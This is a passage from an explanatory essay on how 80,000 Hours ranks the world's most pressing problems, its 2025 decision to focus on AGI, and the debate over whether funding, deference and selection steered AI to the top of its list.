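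The lower part of the list has moved more than the top. A commenter in the same discussion complained that climate change ranked fifth while animal welfare and global health weren't among the top problems. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) announced revisions in October 2024. According to a repost by Small Wars Journal (2026), the order in January 2026 was power-seeking AI, extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics, a group of emerging challenges, great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health, and climate change.

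80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains some of the other changes. Staff added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list, and thought this problem might need extra people even more than AI takeover did because so few worked on it. They removed building effective altruism, improving institutional decision-making and global priorities research. They still consider these activities very important, but found them hard to rank against the problems the activities are meant to help solve.

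### The decision to concentrate on AGI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that it would focus on helping people prepare for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as people can. The forum post and the website version, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), give much the same reasons: AGI might arrive much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier, people could still influence the laws and norms around it, and the organization didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover AI well alongside everything else.

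It kept its old articles online but planned little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and raised its standard for listing such jobs. Work on pandemics or nuclear weapons still qualified if it would help the transition to AGI go well.

The announcement originally described AGI by 2030 as plausible. After January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade", because it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it considered neither period more than 50% likely. It kept the same strategy despite the later forecast, so the decision evidently didn't depend on AGI arriving by 2030.

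What would reverse the decision is less clear. In 2025 staff said they would need fairly strong reasons, such as news about AI's likely course or their own effectiveness, and planned to identify warning signs. A forum user, untanglerfish, asked them to commit publicly to specific triggers, such as returning to a wider focus if AI investment fell below a stated amount or models missed a stated benchmark by 2030. In May, 80,000 Hours (2026) published a strategy with no such trigger, promising only that priorities would change if staff no longer considered AI the most pressing problem.

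Several members of the movement objected to losing a career service that covered many causes. One of them, Rocky, thought the new direction was valuable but wanted it to have a separate name, because smaller projects couldn't quickly replace the refinement, search rankings and trust the service had built over 13 years. Rocky added that if transformative AI is five years away, specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics need to do their best work now, whether or not they accept that forecast. A staff member replied that a separate AI website was still possible, but that the main question was how to use the existing staff and website. The staff member said the existing site didn't convey how urgent the staff thought AI was.

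Even before the shift, a university teacher had told Arden that it was hard to recommend 80,000 Hours to students who weren't longtermists. Arden replied that staff weren't trying to be partisan and were reporting what they thought most pressing. The shift made 80,000 Hours even harder to recommend to those students, though it also made the organization's position easier for students to recognize. 80,000 Hours now refers people with other interests to Probably Good, a career service that covers more causes.

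By May 2026, 80,000 Hours considered AI risks the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It had grown to 50 staff, and according to its *Half-year update*, the new edition of its career guide would include two extra chapters on AI. Its ranking depends on several assumptions, and the organization describes what would happen without some of them.

| Assumptions | Effect on the ranking |
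|---|---|
| AGI may come soon, future generations and animals count, and uncertain work can be worthwhile | AI risks come first |
| Only people count and future generations don't, but AGI could transform the world as soon as 2030 | AI risks and pandemics plausibly stay on top |
| No special priority for AGI, catastrophic risks, future generations or very uncertain work | AI stands out less, and factory farming and global health rise |
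| The same, and animals don't count | Global health might come first |

80,000 Hours also admits that its views on problems other than AI are unlikely to stay current, because it no longer investigates them. If factory farming overtook AI, staff who had stopped studying it probably wouldn't notice. News about other problems is now much less likely to change the ranking than news about AI.

### The case that the rankings were steered

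The accusation that the rankings were steered combines several claims, some much better supported than others. The most familiar is that a few funders pay for most of the research into which causes matter. Coefficient Giving has long been 80,000 Hours' largest donor. 80,000 Hours relies mainly on research and advice from people working on effective altruism, AI and existential risk, and names Coefficient and Forethought as examples of these sources. Coefficient also funds many of the organizations where 80,000 Hours' readers go to work.

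Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that research on existential risk depended too heavily on one outlook, which combined longtermism, a total view of population ethics and hopes for a technological utopia. Few people share that outlook, but its supporters were judging risks on everyone's behalf. Cremer later reported that senior scholars had told them privately that they could lose grants for criticizing leading figures. If researchers believe that some conclusions will lose them funding, that belief can influence their work even when no funder demands a particular conclusion.

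Critics also point out that influential early members cared about AI before they compared causes. Bostrom had been writing about existential risk since 2002. Todd says researchers at Bostrom's institute first introduced 80,000 Hours to the implications of caring about future generations. People whose teachers and friends study AI will hear the best arguments for it early, and may never hear equally good arguments for problems nobody they know works on.

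Newcomers may then accept the ranking on trust, and people who disagree may leave. *Doing EA Better* (2023), an essay by about ten members of the movement, argued that effective altruists mistake seniority and shared values for expertise, and welcome shallow criticism more readily than deep criticism. The writers stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and funding.

Surveys of the movement are consistent with this. In 2019 Rethink Priorities found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% towards reducing long-term and catastrophic risks. In another survey, Moss and Schmiess found that people more involved in the movement gave more support to longtermist causes.

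Pedersen and Moss analyzed about 1,850 responses in *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*. Global health and poverty had been the clear favorite in 2015, but by 2024 AI risk was about equally favored. About 35% of respondents called AI a top priority, and 30% said the same of global health. More engaged and less engaged members gave quite different answers when asked how the movement should divide its resources.

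| Cause area | Highly engaged members | Less engaged members |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes, including global catastrophic risks | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Near-term causes that help people | 29.6% | 45.8% |

We can't tell from these figures whether members are persuaded, defer to others or leave. Suppose a community is evenly divided between AI and global health, and equal numbers of newcomers join each side. If 10% of the AI group and 20% of the health group leave every year, AI's share rises towards two-thirds without anyone changing their mind. Some selection is likely, since 31.5% of respondents in *EA Survey cause prioritization*, an earlier survey of about 3,000 people, thought they probably wouldn't have joined if the movement had backed different causes. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, summarizes a winter 2023–24 survey in which satisfaction with the movement had fallen and one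 complaint was too much emphasis on AI and existential risk.

Deference makes agreement less informative. Suppose AI and health are equally likely to be the better cause, and three people who are each right 70% of the time all choose AI. The chance that they are right is 93% if they judged independently, but 70% if two of them copied the third.

Loose scores make it easier for a community to confirm what it already believes. In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad identified errors in well-known calculations, and all of the errors overstated the value of reducing existential risk. We would expect this if analysts check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, though a critic looking for overestimates will also find mostly overestimates. Arden said staff had discussed Thorstad's arguments and agreed that reducing existential risk probably doesn't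 have "astronomical" value, but still thought it very valuable. Arden's admission that staff views weren't based on the old numbers fits the suspicion that conclusions sometimes shaped the scores.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They connected these ideologies to 20th-century eugenics and argued that AI companies use talk of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability while their systems harm marginalized people and concentrate power. Warnings that a product could end the world can also benefit companies by advertising how powerful it is. Career advisers who take the warnings seriously may then send talented people to work at those companies.

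### How far the replies go

The dates rule out the simplest version of the funding claim, that AI was ranked first because the field already had a lot of money. When 80,000 Hours first put AI at the top, the whole field received roughly $10 million a year, and the largest AI grants came years later. Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the institute where Thorstad worked when he was criticizing the case for existential risk, so its money didn't prevent all dissent.

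But the dates don't show that 80,000 Hours reached its view independently. Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016, the same year that 80,000 Hours ranked it first, and the two organizations drew on the same small group of researchers. By 2025, when 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus, AI grants were growing quickly and its largest donor was making most of them. This doesn't prove that the donor influenced the 2025 decision, but the 2016 dates can't rule it out.

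Scientists outside the movement have since expressed similar concerns. Todd recalls that in 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about an AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But in 2023 hundreds of AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement, had received Open Philanthropy grants, but Hinton and Bengio had long been famous and didn't need the movement's approval.

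The signatories' support is good evidence that the danger is real enough to take seriously. It is much weaker evidence for the career ranking, because they placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and didn't compare the value of another AI safety researcher with that of another malaria researcher. That comparison also depends on how tractable and neglected each problem is, which scientists may not know even if they agree that a problem is important.

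AI has also progressed quickly, as some people expected. According to Todd, the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus has fallen from 50 years away in 2020 to about five. Pedersen and Moss found that agreement with longtermism fell slightly between 2022 and 2024 while AI rose in members' priorities. This suggests that longtermist philosophy wasn't the main reason for AI's recent rise in priority, and that events probably played a part. But fast progress doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is, or whether one more person can do much about it.

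Berger's change of mind is useful evidence because he spent most of his career at Coefficient Giving on global health and wellbeing. In its annual letter, he writes that he was initially skeptical that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. For several years he half expected AI progress to slow, and each year it didn't. He now thinks people with short timelines have predicted events much more accurately than he has, and he increasingly regards continued fast progress as the default.

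Berger's background gave him less reason than most to want this conclusion. But his testimony isn't independent of the community, because he runs the largest funder in the field and works with people who reached the conclusion before he did. He warns that projecting recent trends forward is how investors create bubbles. His letter is more about the speed of AI progress than about whether safety grants work, and he doesn't claim that safety grants do more good than health grants.

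The claim about AI companies doesn't explain how the ranking began. OpenAI was a few months old in early 2016 and Anthropic didn't exist until 2021, so neither had much of a business to promote. The conflict of interest is more serious now because shares in AI companies could soon fund a large part of philanthropy, including research on which causes deserve the money. Researchers may hesitate to recommend policies that would lower the value of those shares, even if they believe AI is dangerous.

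None of these replies addresses the claims about deference and selection. The surveys can't distinguish people who were persuaded from those who deferred or left, and outsiders can't see the advisers' answers behind the ranking. Still, the community hasn't become uniform. Even highly engaged members would give longtermist causes less than 40% of the movement's resources, a much more even division than in 80,000 Hours' strategy.

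If social pressure steered a ranking towards AI, AI's top position is weaker evidence that it is the most pressing problem, but not evidence that it isn't. Suppose someone initially gives AI a 30% chance of being the most pressing problem. If a careful process would choose AI 90% of the time when it is the most pressing and 10% of the time when it isn't, seeing AI at the top should raise that chance to 79%. If social pressure raised the 10% to 60%, the chance should rise only to 39%. Readers who suspect steering therefore have reason to put little weight on AI's position in the list and to judge the evidence about the risk, the research and the funding for themselves.
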